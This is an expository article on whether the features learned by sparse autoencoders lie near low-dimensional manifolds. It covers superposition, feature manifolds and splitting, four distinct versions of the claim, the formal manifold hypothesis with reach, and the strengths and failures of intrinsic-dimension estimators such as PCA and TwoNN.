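# Do the features learned by sparse autoencoders lie near a low-dimensional manifold?

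## Sparse autoencoders, features and manifolds

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one. It rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions from a learned set, which may contain thousands or millions. Each learned unit, together with its direction, is a feature. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. This has made SAEs popular in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks compute.

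Features that respond to related things often point in nearly the same direction. Some researchers make the stronger claim that features lie on or near a manifold, which is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue that looks flat up close, as the Earth does to someone standing on it. If they are right, a long list of features may be samples from a much smaller number of continuous shapes, which would reflect the structure of the data. The claim has several distinct versions, which differ in what is supposed to lie on the manifold.

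### Activations, features and codes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token position. An activation is a point in a space with one axis for each number. Vision models have activations for patches of an image, and genomic models have them for positions in a DNA sequence.

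The individual numbers make poor units of analysis. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An SAE looks instead for directions that need not line up with any one axis. Its encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every feature i:

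fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned list of weights and cᵢ a learned offset. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The full list of strengths is the code for that activation. From the code, the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the activation:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The vector b is a fixed offset. Each dᵢ is a decoder direction, a vector of length one that feature i adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its strength. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to minimise a loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

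loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error. The sum of strengths is a sparsity penalty (the "L1 penalty"), which pushes most strengths to exactly zero. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up to use fewer active features. Without this kind of pressure, an SAE could rebuild the same activation in countless ways, most of them uninformative, because it usually has more features than the activation has numbers. Many recent SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest strengths, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*.

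An SAE's L0 is the average number of features active on one activation. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) used an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. The SAE had about 16,000 features and an average L0 of 41, so a typical code was a list of about 16,000 numbers, of which about 40 were nonzero.

### Why one would expect scattered directions

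*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) sets out two hypotheses behind this design. The first is the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a network represents each concept (a property of the input) as a direction in activation space. To represent several concepts at once, the network adds their directions, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that older language systems assigned to words, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) adds an argument from architecture. Most of a network's computation consists of linear maps, and a later layer can pick out a concept in a single step if it has its own direction.

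Superposition is the idea that a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. The standard measure of how close two vectors are to perpendicular is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length one, it equals their dot product.

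The price of superposition is interference. Suppose an activation is a sum of concept directions dⱼ with strengths fⱼ, and a later layer reads concept i by taking the dot product with dᵢ. It obtains

x · dᵢ = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ (dⱼ · dᵢ)

where the sum runs over every other concept j. The sum is noise. It stays small if the cosine similarities are small and if few concepts are present at once, which is why the hypothesis relies on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the trade in tiny networks that had to store five synthetic properties in two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90% it stored all five, with their directions spread out as a pentagon.

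This account treats each concept as a separate item that interference pushes away from all the others alike, so it doesn't predict that related concepts will lie near one another. Bricken and colleagues later named this the isotropic superposition model, in which discrete, one-dimensional features repel each other and end up roughly evenly spaced. In a high-dimensional space, random directions already come close to this arrangement. The cosine similarity of two random directions in D dimensions is typically of the order of 1/√D, a scaling that *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic activations, uses when generating its own directions. For D = 2,304 that is 1/48, or about 0.02. If the isotropic model were right, an SAE's decoder directions would look much like random points on a high-dimensional sphere, and one could learn nothing about a feature from its neighbours.

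### A circle in 2,304 dimensions

Manifolds bring in two different notions of dimension, and a circle is enough to separate them. Take activations of 2,304 numbers each, a realistic width for a small language model, and suppose the model represents the hour of the day as a position on a circle:

m(θ) = c + r(cos θ · u + sin θ · v)

The vector c is the centre of the circle, r is its radius, and u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. As the angle θ runs through a full turn, all 2,304 numbers may change, but θ alone is enough to locate the point. The intrinsic dimension of a manifold is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, which is 1 for the circle. The span dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the manifold (the subspace need not pass through the origin). A circle fits in a plane but not in a straight line, so its span dimension is 2.

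Principal component analysis (PCA), the most common tool for examining such data, measures span. It finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. For evenly spaced points on the circle, PCA returns two components, each with half the variance. It would return the same split for a filled disc, whose intrinsic dimension is 2.

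The gap between the two dimensions can be much wider. Adding cos 2θ and sin 2θ to the circle along two new axes, then cos 3θ and sin 3θ along two more, still gives a closed loop on which one number locates every point. The loop's span dimension is now 6, and each further frequency adds another 2. A one-dimensional curve can therefore have many principal components.

The hour circle would be an example of a feature manifold, a manifold in activation space whose points represent the values of one concept. This idea departs sharply from isotropic superposition. For example, if the circle is centred on the origin, the directions for two successive hours are 15 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

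### How the idea took shape

Long before SAEs, machine-learning researchers supposed that natural data fill only a thin, low-dimensional part of the space that could contain them, an idea known as the manifold hypothesis. For example, photographs of a chair on a turntable have millions of pixels each, but they differ only in the chair's angle. Something similar seems to hold inside language models. Li and colleagues cite earlier work, which found that activations have an intrinsic dimension far below their full width. But the decoder directions an SAE learns are a separate set of points, and they could in principle be scattered widely even where the activations are not.

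In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing size on a one-layer language model with 512-dimensional activations and found that the features came in clusters. In an SAE with 512 features, a single feature responded to base64, a scheme for writing binary data as text. With 4,096 features there were three: one that mostly fired on letters, one that mostly fired on digits, and one that fired on base64 strings that encoded ordinary text. With 16,384 there were many more. This is feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one feature with several more specific ones. The more specific features had small angles between their decoder directions, contrary to the isotropic picture. The splits did not form a tree, because features could merge as well as split from one SAE size to the next.

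Bricken and colleagues favoured the explanation that related features have similar effects on the model's output. For example, a feature for base64 digits and a feature for base64 letters predict nearly the same next tokens, so their directions end up close together. They also raised the possibility of higher-dimensional "feature manifolds", and suggested that the splitting might have continued because no finite list of one-dimensional features could uniquely describe some of these manifolds.

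In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found the same patterns at a far larger scale. They trained three SAEs, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. A 2026 reissue of the report, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), describes the neighbourhoods of several features, measured by cosine similarity. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio are close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest SAE split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in that neighbourhood of the smallest, so splitting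 does not account for everything that a larger SAE adds.

These neighbourhoods are good evidence against evenly spaced directions but weak evidence for manifolds, because a finite set of discrete concepts that resemble one another to varying degrees would also produce them. Splitting could in principle distinguish a finite set from a continuum, since larger SAEs would eventually stop finding new features only if the set were finite, but the set may be too large to exhaust in practice. The SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of them. Rare concepts could keep producing new features in SAEs much larger than any trained so far.

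Both reports studied models that are now long out of date, and later tests of SAEs have had mixed results. Peng and colleagues describe two large evaluations in which simpler methods beat SAEs at detecting known concepts and, in one of them, at steering a model's output. After these evaluations, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority. But Peng and colleagues defend SAEs as a way to find concepts that nobody specified in advance, and searching for unexpected geometry is arguably that kind of task.

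*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) strengthened the case for feature manifolds by reporting groups of features that trace circles, including one with the days of the week in order. An early version of the paper prompted Chris Olah of Anthropic to revisit the linear representation hypothesis in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), in a note he described as informal. He explained that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which he had co-written, combined two separate claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Linear behaviour means that the contributions of different features add up, and that a stronger presence of a feature scales the same vector. Olah considered this the deeper property, and a manifold can have it.

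Scaling restricts the manifold's shape. If a concept has value θ and intensity a, it must contribute a · m(θ) to the activation, so the contributions for each θ lie on a ray from the origin (ignoring any fixed offset). For example, a circle around the origin becomes a filled disc when all intensities from zero to some maximum are included. The manifold's intrinsic dimension is 2 if intensity counts as a coordinate and 1 otherwise.

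Researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one concept off the activations along one direction, and take its success as evidence for one-dimensional features. But a probe for "Tuesday" could succeed just as well if Tuesday were one point on a circle, because each ray has a fixed meaning and the probe would find the ray through that point. A circle has infinitely many such rays, none of them privileged, and an SAE must cover them with a finite number of features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examines how SAEs do this on synthetic manifolds.

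Olah also warned against reading too much into a clean picture from PCA. Neighbouring points on a manifold are nearly parallel and therefore hard to tell apart, so the network may bend the manifold through extra dimensions to separate them. The later principal components, which look like noise, would then carry part of the geometry.

He was less sure what distinguishes a manifold from a collection of one-dimensional features that occur together. He suggested looking for continuity. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" at a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that the circle exists between the named days as well as at them.

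## Four different claims about features and manifolds

Olah's test for continuity applies to one group of features at a time. Other researchers study all of an SAE's decoder directions together, or its codes. "Features lie near a manifold" can therefore mean at least four different claims, which differ in what the points are and which space they are in. Below, the SAE has m features and each activation is a vector of D numbers.

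The cloud claim is that all, or nearly all, of the decoder directions lie close to one low-dimensional manifold. Li and colleagues treat the directions as a single point cloud and report that it is not isotropic, meaning that it extends further along some axes than others. This is a much weaker property than lying near a low-dimensional manifold, because a cloud shaped like a stretched ball also has it and still fills every dimension.

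The proximity claim is that each decoder direction lies close to the set that the activations occupy. Activations vary in length but decoder directions do not, so it is natural to compare them by angle. The claim then requires that every feature i has some activation x for which x − b has a cosine similarity close to 1 with the decoder direction dᵢ. It does not require a low dimension, so it concerns manifolds only if the activations themselves lie near one. The claim is most plausible in early layers. Li and colleagues report that many features in the early layers of Gemma-2-2b correspond to a single token, and that their directions are often closely related to the matching activations.

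The group claim is that particular groups of features each cover a feature manifold, meaning that every point on the manifold is, within a small error, a sum of positive multiples of a few directions from the group. These directions need not be similar. For example, u, −u, v and −v can build every point of a circle in the plane of u and v, although any two of them are perpendicular or opposite. Engels and colleagues searched for groups by clustering directions with high cosine similarity. They argued that a sparsity penalty favours many similar directions over two perpendicular ones that must both be active. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* objects that the directions covering a manifold may be nearly perpendicular, in which case this search would miss the group.

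The code claim is that the codes lie near a low-dimensional set in an m-dimensional space, where m is usually much larger than D. One could change every decoder direction without changing the codes, so the code claim alone implies nothing about where the directions point.

### Three counterexamples

The cloud, proximity and group claims are logically independent, since each can hold while the other two fail. The cases below show this, even if training never produces them.

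Suppose a model represents 1,000 cyclical concepts as circles of radius 1 around the origin, in 1,000 mutually perpendicular planes. Each activation is the sum of one point from each of 20 circles, and the SAE has 24 features spaced evenly around every circle. The group claim holds 1,000 times over. The proximity claim fails, because 20 perpendicular contributions of length 1 add up to an activation of length √20, whose cosine similarity with any one decoder direction is at most 1/√20, or 0.22. The cloud claim fails too, because the circles extend into 2,000 different dimensions and points on different circles are always √2 apart. (This last verdict assumes some limit on the manifold's size, since 1,000 separate circles technically form a one-dimensional manifold in 1,000 pieces.)

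Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) use this picture in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They assume that concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each decoder direction lies inside one of them, though they acknowledge that real features violate this assumption. *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) takes a similar view of data in general. It credits the mathematician Gilad Lerman and his collaborators with observing that real data are more likely to fit a set of manifolds than a single one.

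The proximity claim can hold without the others. Suppose each activation contains exactly one of 16,000 unrelated concepts, and the concepts have random directions in 2,304 dimensions. An SAE with one feature per concept has decoder directions that match the activations exactly. But the directions are scattered over a high-dimensional sphere, and no concept has a continuous range of values for a group of features to cover.

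The cloud claim can also hold alone. For example, the decoder directions could be spaced evenly around a circle on the unit sphere, each at 60 degrees to a central axis, and assigned arbitrarily to unrelated concepts. They would all lie on a one-dimensional manifold, but the group claim would fail because position on the circle wouldn't correspond to the value of any variable. If every activation also combined three features equally spaced around the circle, with roughly equal strengths, their components perpendicular to the axis would nearly cancel. The activation would then point almost along the axis, about 60 degrees from every decoder direction, so the proximity claim would fail too.

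Evidence for one claim therefore can't be treated as evidence for the others. For example, a circle of weekday features supports the claim about groups of features, but it has little bearing on whether thousands of other directions lie on the same surface.

### A curve through any set of points

Without further limits on the manifold, the claim "near a low-dimensional manifold" is true of any finite set of points, because a smooth curve can pass through all of them in any order. The 16,000 random directions above therefore lie exactly on a one-dimensional manifold, but it has to be very long. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and therefore about √2 apart, so a curve through all of them must be more than 20,000 units long. If the directions lay on a circle of radius 1, a curve of length 6.3 would be enough.

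Even with a limit on its length, a one-dimensional curve can still pass close to every point of a two-dimensional set. For example, a spiral only about 157 units long, with a gap of 0.02 between successive turns, passes within 0.01 of every point in a filled disc of radius 1. The spiral's weakness is that it repeatedly passes very close to itself.

The reach of a manifold detects this. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) defines it as the largest number τ such that every point at a distance less than τ from the manifold has a unique nearest point on it. A circle of radius r has reach r, because its centre is equally far from every point on the circle, while any point closer to the circle has only one nearest point. A flat plane has infinite reach. Sharp bends lower the reach, and so do places where the manifold nearly returns to itself. A point halfway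 between two turns of the spiral has a nearest point on each, so the spiral's reach is at most 0.01.

An equivalent formula, due to the mathematician Herbert Federer, uses pairs of points a and b on the manifold. If h is the distance from b to the tangent line (or tangent plane) at a, then

1/τ = the supremum of 2h / ‖a − b‖² over all pairs

The supremum is the largest value, or the limit that the values approach. On a circle of radius r, h is always ‖a − b‖²/(2r), so every pair gives 1/r.

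The formal manifold hypothesis of Fefferman and colleagues has four parameters: a dimension d, a volume V, a reach τ and an error ε. It holds for a probability distribution on the unit ball if some d-dimensional manifold M in the ball, smooth and without edges, satisfies three conditions:

- its volume is at most V (for a curve this means length, for a surface area)
- its reach is at least τ
- the average of dist(x, M)² over the distribution is at most ε

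The average allows for a few outliers. Fefferman and colleagues cite a study of 3 × 3-pixel image patches as an example of data that fit this description. The patches are points in nine dimensions, but they lie approximately on a two-dimensional surface called a Klein bottle.

Their main result is an algorithm that tests the hypothesis from random samples. It returns one of two verdicts, where C is a constant that depends only on d:

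- there is a manifold with volume at most CV, reach at least τ/C and average squared distance at most Cε
- there is no manifold with volume at most V/C, reach at least Cτ and average squared distance at most ε/C

At least one verdict is always true, because any manifold that met the strict limits in the second would also meet the loose limits in the first. In borderline cases both are true and the algorithm may return either. It returns a true verdict with probability at least 1 − δ, for any δ the user chooses, given a number of samples of the order of

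n = [N ln⁴(N/ε) + ln(1/δ)] / ε², where N = V · [1/τᵈ + 1/(ετ)^(d/2)]

N does not depend on D, the width of the surrounding space. Narayanan and Mitter had already shown in *Sample complexity of testing the manifold hypothesis* that, with limits on dimension, volume and curvature, the number of samples needed to fit a nearly optimal manifold can be independent of D. The intrinsic dimension d is in the exponent, so with V = 6.3, τ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, N is about 100 for d = 1 and about 2 trillion for d = 10.

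Nobody could run this test on a realistic SAE, because the number of arithmetic steps grows exponentially with n. The theorem also assumes independent samples, whereas the decoder directions are all trained jointly. It is useful here as a standard of precision. Anyone who makes the cloud claim should be able to give a rough dimension, size, reach and error, because for some choices of these values the claim is true of random directions.

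Interpretability researchers usually use "manifold" more loosely. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* describes its use of the word as "partly convention" and "partly hope". It applies the word to curved, low-dimensional structures that representations seem to lie on, and leaves open whether these structures meet the strict definition.

### What sparsity guarantees

The code claim is partly true of every SAE, whatever the data. Suppose an activation has 41 active features, the average in the SAE that Li and colleagues studied. A small change in the activation will usually alter the 41 strengths without switching any feature on or off. The code then moves within a flat, 41-dimensional piece of code space, and the reconstruction x̂ has at most 41 local degrees of freedom. If an SAE keeps only the K largest strengths, its reconstruction has at most K local degrees of freedom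 at every activation.

Pure noise would give the same result if the SAE used 41 features to approximate it. The dimension of 41 therefore only restates the L0, even though it is much lower than the width of 2,304. It also applies only to the reconstruction, x̂. The remainder, x − x̂, is not limited to 41 dimensions, and it contains any structure that the SAE misses.

The flat pieces together also do not form a low-dimensional manifold in the bounded sense, because they extend along all 16,000 axes. Each choice of 41 features out of 16,000 gives a different piece, and there are roughly 10¹²³ such choices.

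The code claim goes beyond sparsity when the codes have fewer degrees of freedom than L0 allows. For example, points on a circle of fixed radius might be coded by 24 evenly spaced features, with only the two features nearest to each point active. Sparsity allows two degrees of freedom, but the codes have one, because the strength of one active feature determines the strength of the other. Also, only 24 of the 276 possible pairs of features occur, and they form a loop: 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 24 and 1.

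Co-occurrence could explain part of this pattern, since two discrete concepts that tend to occur together would also have related strengths and appear in few combinations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* warns that features may be active together because they represent the same manifold or merely because their concepts appear in the same texts. A closed loop of pairs, with strengths that pass smoothly from each feature to the next, is much harder to explain by co-occurrence. The loop should at least disappear in a null model with the same L0.

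Sparsity can also increase the number of feature directions an SAE needs. Suppose an SAE had to reconstruct a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin with only one active feature at a time. With n evenly spaced features, the largest error would be sin(π/n). Keeping the error to at most 0.1 would take 32 features, and 0.01 would take 315. If two features could be active at once, three directions 120 degrees apart would reconstruct the whole circle exactly.

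*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a general version of this argument. Suppose a concept's subspace has more dimensions than the number of directions that can be active for it at once. The total number of directions needed then grows without bound as the permitted error shrinks, provided that the concept's values vary richly enough. The concept must have more than one dimension for this to happen, but it doesn't have to be curved. A filled disc would cause the same splitting as a circle, so many similar decoder directions are not by themselves evidence of a curve.

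### Sums of manifolds

An activation normally reflects many concepts at once, so a feature manifold rarely appears by itself. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* models this as an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₛ

Each pⱼ is a point on the manifold of a different concept, and s is much smaller than the total number of concepts. For a fixed choice of concepts, the possible activations form a Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of one point from each manifold. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. The paper uses the mixture because it is precise enough to support proofs, but does not claim that real networks satisfy it.

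The dimensions add up in such a sum. If two points lie on circles in perpendicular planes, their sum takes two coordinates to specify, and the possible sums form a torus (the surface of a doughnut) with a span dimension of 4. With 20 circles, the intrinsic dimension is 20 and the span dimension is 40, or less if the planes overlap. Across a whole dataset, different activations combine different sets of 20 concepts, so the span is larger still. Every concept in a model could therefore be one-dimensional while the activations are not low-dimensional in any useful sense. An estimate of the activations' intrinsic dimension would reflect how many concepts are present at once, but would not give the dimension of any one concept.

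A mixture of this kind needs a rule for what counts as one manifold, since a plane can also be described as the sum of two lines. Engels and colleagues call a multidimensional feature reducible if a rotation and a shift can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. (Their "feature" is a property of the model's representation, not a unit of an SAE.) Location might be reducible because a place's latitude and longitude might be independent. Dog breeds might be reducible because a dog normally has one breed, so different breeds would not be active together. A circle is irreducible because, however it is rotated, its horizontal coordinate determines the vertical one up to sign. In their version of the superposition hypothesis, activations are sums of many irreducible features in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with few features active at once.

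The summands need not be curved, either. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel and Wang, 2025) proposes that the activations of DINO, an image model, are sums of weighted averages. Each average mixes a few landmarks, such as a rabbit among animals or brown among colours. The proposal is based on the model's architecture, in which each attention head, a component that moves information between positions, outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the outputs of different heads are added together. The averages of a finite set of landmarks fill a flat-sided solid, so a concept would correspond to a region of that solid rather than to a single direction.

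The last complication is that a concept can be present more or less strongly. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) write each concept's contribution as ρv, where the number ρ measures how strongly the concept is present and the unit vector v encodes its value. If v never changes, this is again the linear representation hypothesis. Otherwise, they assume a continuous one-to-one match between values and directions. An interval of values then gives a curve of directions, a cycle gives a closed loop, and a finite list of values gives separate points.

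When strength varies, the curve becomes a cone of rays from the origin, with one more dimension than the curve. Likewise, a single point becomes a ray. An activation with 20 cyclical concepts of variable strength therefore has up to 40 degrees of freedom, as many as one with 40 discrete concepts. The dimension of the activations alone cannot distinguish circles from straight rays.

The cone also fits the formal manifold hypothesis badly. It has a sharp tip, except in flat cases such as the disc swept out by a circle around the origin. Some points arbitrarily close to the tip have more than one nearest point on the cone, so the reach is zero however gently the original curve bends. Dividing each contribution by its length recovers the curve, but only after separating that contribution from the other concepts in the activation. Decoder directions already have length one, so they can trace the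 curve even when the activations fill the cone. Whether they do so in practice may depend on how much the strength varies. In toy experiments by Michaud and colleagues, SAEs spread their directions around a circle of fixed radius but did not tile manifolds whose radius varied.

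## How intrinsic dimension is estimated, and where the estimates fail

Nobody can run the test of Fefferman and colleagues on a realistic SAE, so researchers usually settle for an estimator, a procedure that takes a finite set of points and returns one number as the dimension. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, point out that a finite set has no intrinsic dimension, because a curve can pass through all of its points. Estimators therefore assume that the points came from a manifold, and estimate the dimension of that manifold. A consistent estimator converges to the true dimension as the number of independent samples grows, but this doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate from a finite sample, and many of the failures come from having too little data.

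### Measuring span

PCA on the whole set of points yields D eigenvalues, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_D, which are the variances along D perpendicular directions. The simplest estimate is the number of components needed to reach some share of the total variance, often 90% or 95%. The participation ratio does without a threshold:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

It equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and D if every direction has the same variance, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) explain in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Both methods measure span, so for any number of evenly spaced points they return 2 on a circle and 6 on the closed loop with three frequencies from the first section.

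These measures can still disagree widely. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1,000 and another 1,000 directions have a variance of 1 each. The participation ratio is 2,000² / (1,000² + 1,000), or about 4. Reaching 90% of the variance takes 801 components, and the true span dimension is 1,001. The participation ratio weights each direction by its share of the variance, so unlike the true span dimension, it can fall below the intrinsic dimension. This seems to have happened in Salvatore and colleagues' results for photographs from a single class of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They report a participation ratio of about 10 and an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 20.

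A small sample also limits how many dimensions the data can span, because N points always fit in a flat subspace of N − 1 dimensions, whatever their distribution. It lowers the participation ratio well before that limit applies. For N points drawn from a D-dimensional distribution with equal variance in every direction, the ratio is roughly DN / (D + N), so 1,000 points in 2,304 dimensions would give about 700 instead of 2,304.

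### Measuring at close range

Estimators of intrinsic dimension use each point's neighbourhood, where a smooth manifold is nearly flat. Local PCA takes a point's k nearest neighbours, computes the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix and counts the large ones. The estimate depends on the cut-off for "large". On a circle, a neighbourhood that covers a 60-degree arc has a second eigenvalue about 2% as large as the first, because the arc bends. Counting eigenvalues above 5% of the largest therefore gives a dimension of 1, while a 1% cut-off gives 2. A shorter arc would reduce the second eigenvalue but would contain fewer points, and local PCA cannot detect more than k dimensions from k neighbours. Binnie and colleagues describe several such rules and warn that the output can be very sensitive to the chosen cut-off. One alternative is to shuffle each coordinate independently across the neighbours,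 which destroys any relation between coordinates, and to keep only the eigenvalues that exceed those of the shuffled data.

Other estimators use nothing but distances. The volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius r is proportional to rᵈ, so the number of points within r of a given point should grow at the same rate. To find the correlation dimension, one computes C(r), the share of all pairs of points that are closer together than r, at two small radii:

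d ≈ [ln C(r₂) − ln C(r₁)] / [ln r₂ − ln r₁]

If data lie on a curve, doubling the radius of a ball doubles the number of points inside it. In 10 dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the count by about 1,000, and in 50 by about 10¹⁵, so no real dataset has enough points to cover a wide range of radii. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a fundamental limitation of methods that count points in balls, because the number of points needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension.

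The maximum-likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel uses the distances r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ r_k from a point to its k nearest neighbours:

d̂ = (k − 1) / [ln(r_k/r₁) + ln(r_k/r₂) + … + ln(r_k/r_(k−1))]

If the density of points is constant, each of the k − 1 nearer neighbours is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r_k. The fraction of the ball's volume closer to the centre than a given neighbour is (rⱼ/r_k)ᵈ, and this fraction is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Its natural logarithm therefore averages −1, so ln(r_k/rⱼ) averages 1/d.

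Replacing k − 1 with k − 2 in the numerator removes the bias for large samples, and the variance is then d²/(k − 3). With d = 10 and k = 20, the standard error at a single point is 2.4, so one has to combine estimates from many points. Levina and Bickel averaged them. MacKay and Ghahramani later argued for averaging their reciprocals and inverting the result, which Binnie and colleagues describe as a significant improvement when k is small.

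### The two nearest neighbours

Facco and colleagues' TwoNN estimator uses only two distances per point and is now among the most common choices. For example, *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) applied it to activations from 28 language models, together with the Levina–Bickel estimator and a later variant of TwoNN.

1. Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The ball out to the nearest neighbour has volume V₁ = ωr₁ᵈ, where ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The shell between the two neighbours has volume V₂ = ω(r₂ᵈ − r₁ᵈ).
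2. If the density is constant, V₁ and V₂ are independent random quantities with the same exponential distribution. The probability that V₂/V₁ is at most t is then t/(1 + t), whatever the density.
3. Write μ for the ratio r₂/r₁. Then V₂/V₁ = μᵈ − 1. Putting t = mᵈ − 1 into the previous formula gives the probability that μ is at most m, which is F(m) = 1 − m⁻ᵈ.
4. It follows that ln μ has an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. With N points, the maximum-likelihood estimate is d = N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N).

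The last formula is the Levina–Bickel estimator with k = 2 and averaged reciprocals. In a slight variation, Facco and colleagues plotted −ln(1 − F) against ln μ and fitted a straight line through the origin, whose slope is d.

Facco and colleagues tested their estimator on three sets of 2,500 points. For a 14-dimensional cube with opposite faces joined so that it had no edges, the estimate was 14.09. For a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, it was 2.01, whereas PCA would count three components. For a 20-dimensional cloud with many outlying points, it was only 6.05, because a few very large ratios tilted the fitted line. They therefore left the largest 10% of ratios out of the fit, which raised the last estimate to 22.16 and barely changed the other two.

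The formula for F also shows why high dimensions are hard to measure. The median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for d = 2, 1.07 for d = 10 and 1.014 for d = 50, so in 50 dimensions the second neighbour is typically only 1.4% further away than the first. Small systematic distortions are then a much bigger problem than random error, which has a standard error of about d/√N, or 1% of d for 10,000 independent ratios. Suppose a distortion raises every ln μ by 0.005. In two dimensions the average rises from 0.5 to 0.505, and the estimate falls from 2 to 1.98. In 50 dimensions the average rises from 0.02 to 0.025, and the estimate falls from 50 to 40.

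### Sources of error

Having too few points is the most common source of distortion. TwoNN assumes that the manifold is flat and the density constant out to each point's second-nearest neighbour. With a fixed number of points, that neighbour is farther away in higher dimensions. If a cube with sides of length 1 is divided into 16,000 equal cubes, one for each point, the smaller cubes have sides of 0.008 in two dimensions, 0.38 in 10 and 0.82 in 50. In 50 dimensions, even the nearest neighbour is therefore far away relative to the size of the point set, and the estimate reflects the set's overall shape. Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, placed 2,500 points on spheres of 10 to 40 dimensions. TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew as the dimension rose. For this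 reason, Salvatore and colleagues treat TwoNN estimates as lower bounds.

Edges also make dimension hard to estimate, because points near them lack neighbours on one side. Almost every point in a high-dimensional ball is near the edge. The outer 5% of the radius contains about 10% of the ball's volume in two dimensions but 92% in 50. Binnie and colleagues report that researchers commonly blame edges and small samples for low estimates, but estimates can also be too high. Facco and colleagues found that sharp boundaries made TwoNN overestimate the dimension of ordinary cubes, and Binnie and colleagues found that overestimates were common for points sampled from SO(n), the set of all rotations of n-dimensional space. TwoNN estimates are therefore likely to be too low in high dimensions, but they are not strict lower bounds.

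Noise raises the estimate because it spreads points in every direction at short range. Facco and colleagues sampled 50,000 points from a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With random subsets of about 1,000 points, neighbours were far enough apart that the noise didn't matter, and TwoNN returned 2. With more points, neighbours were closer together and the estimate rose, so collecting more data can make the estimate worse. They recommend plotting the estimate against subset size and looking for a plateau.

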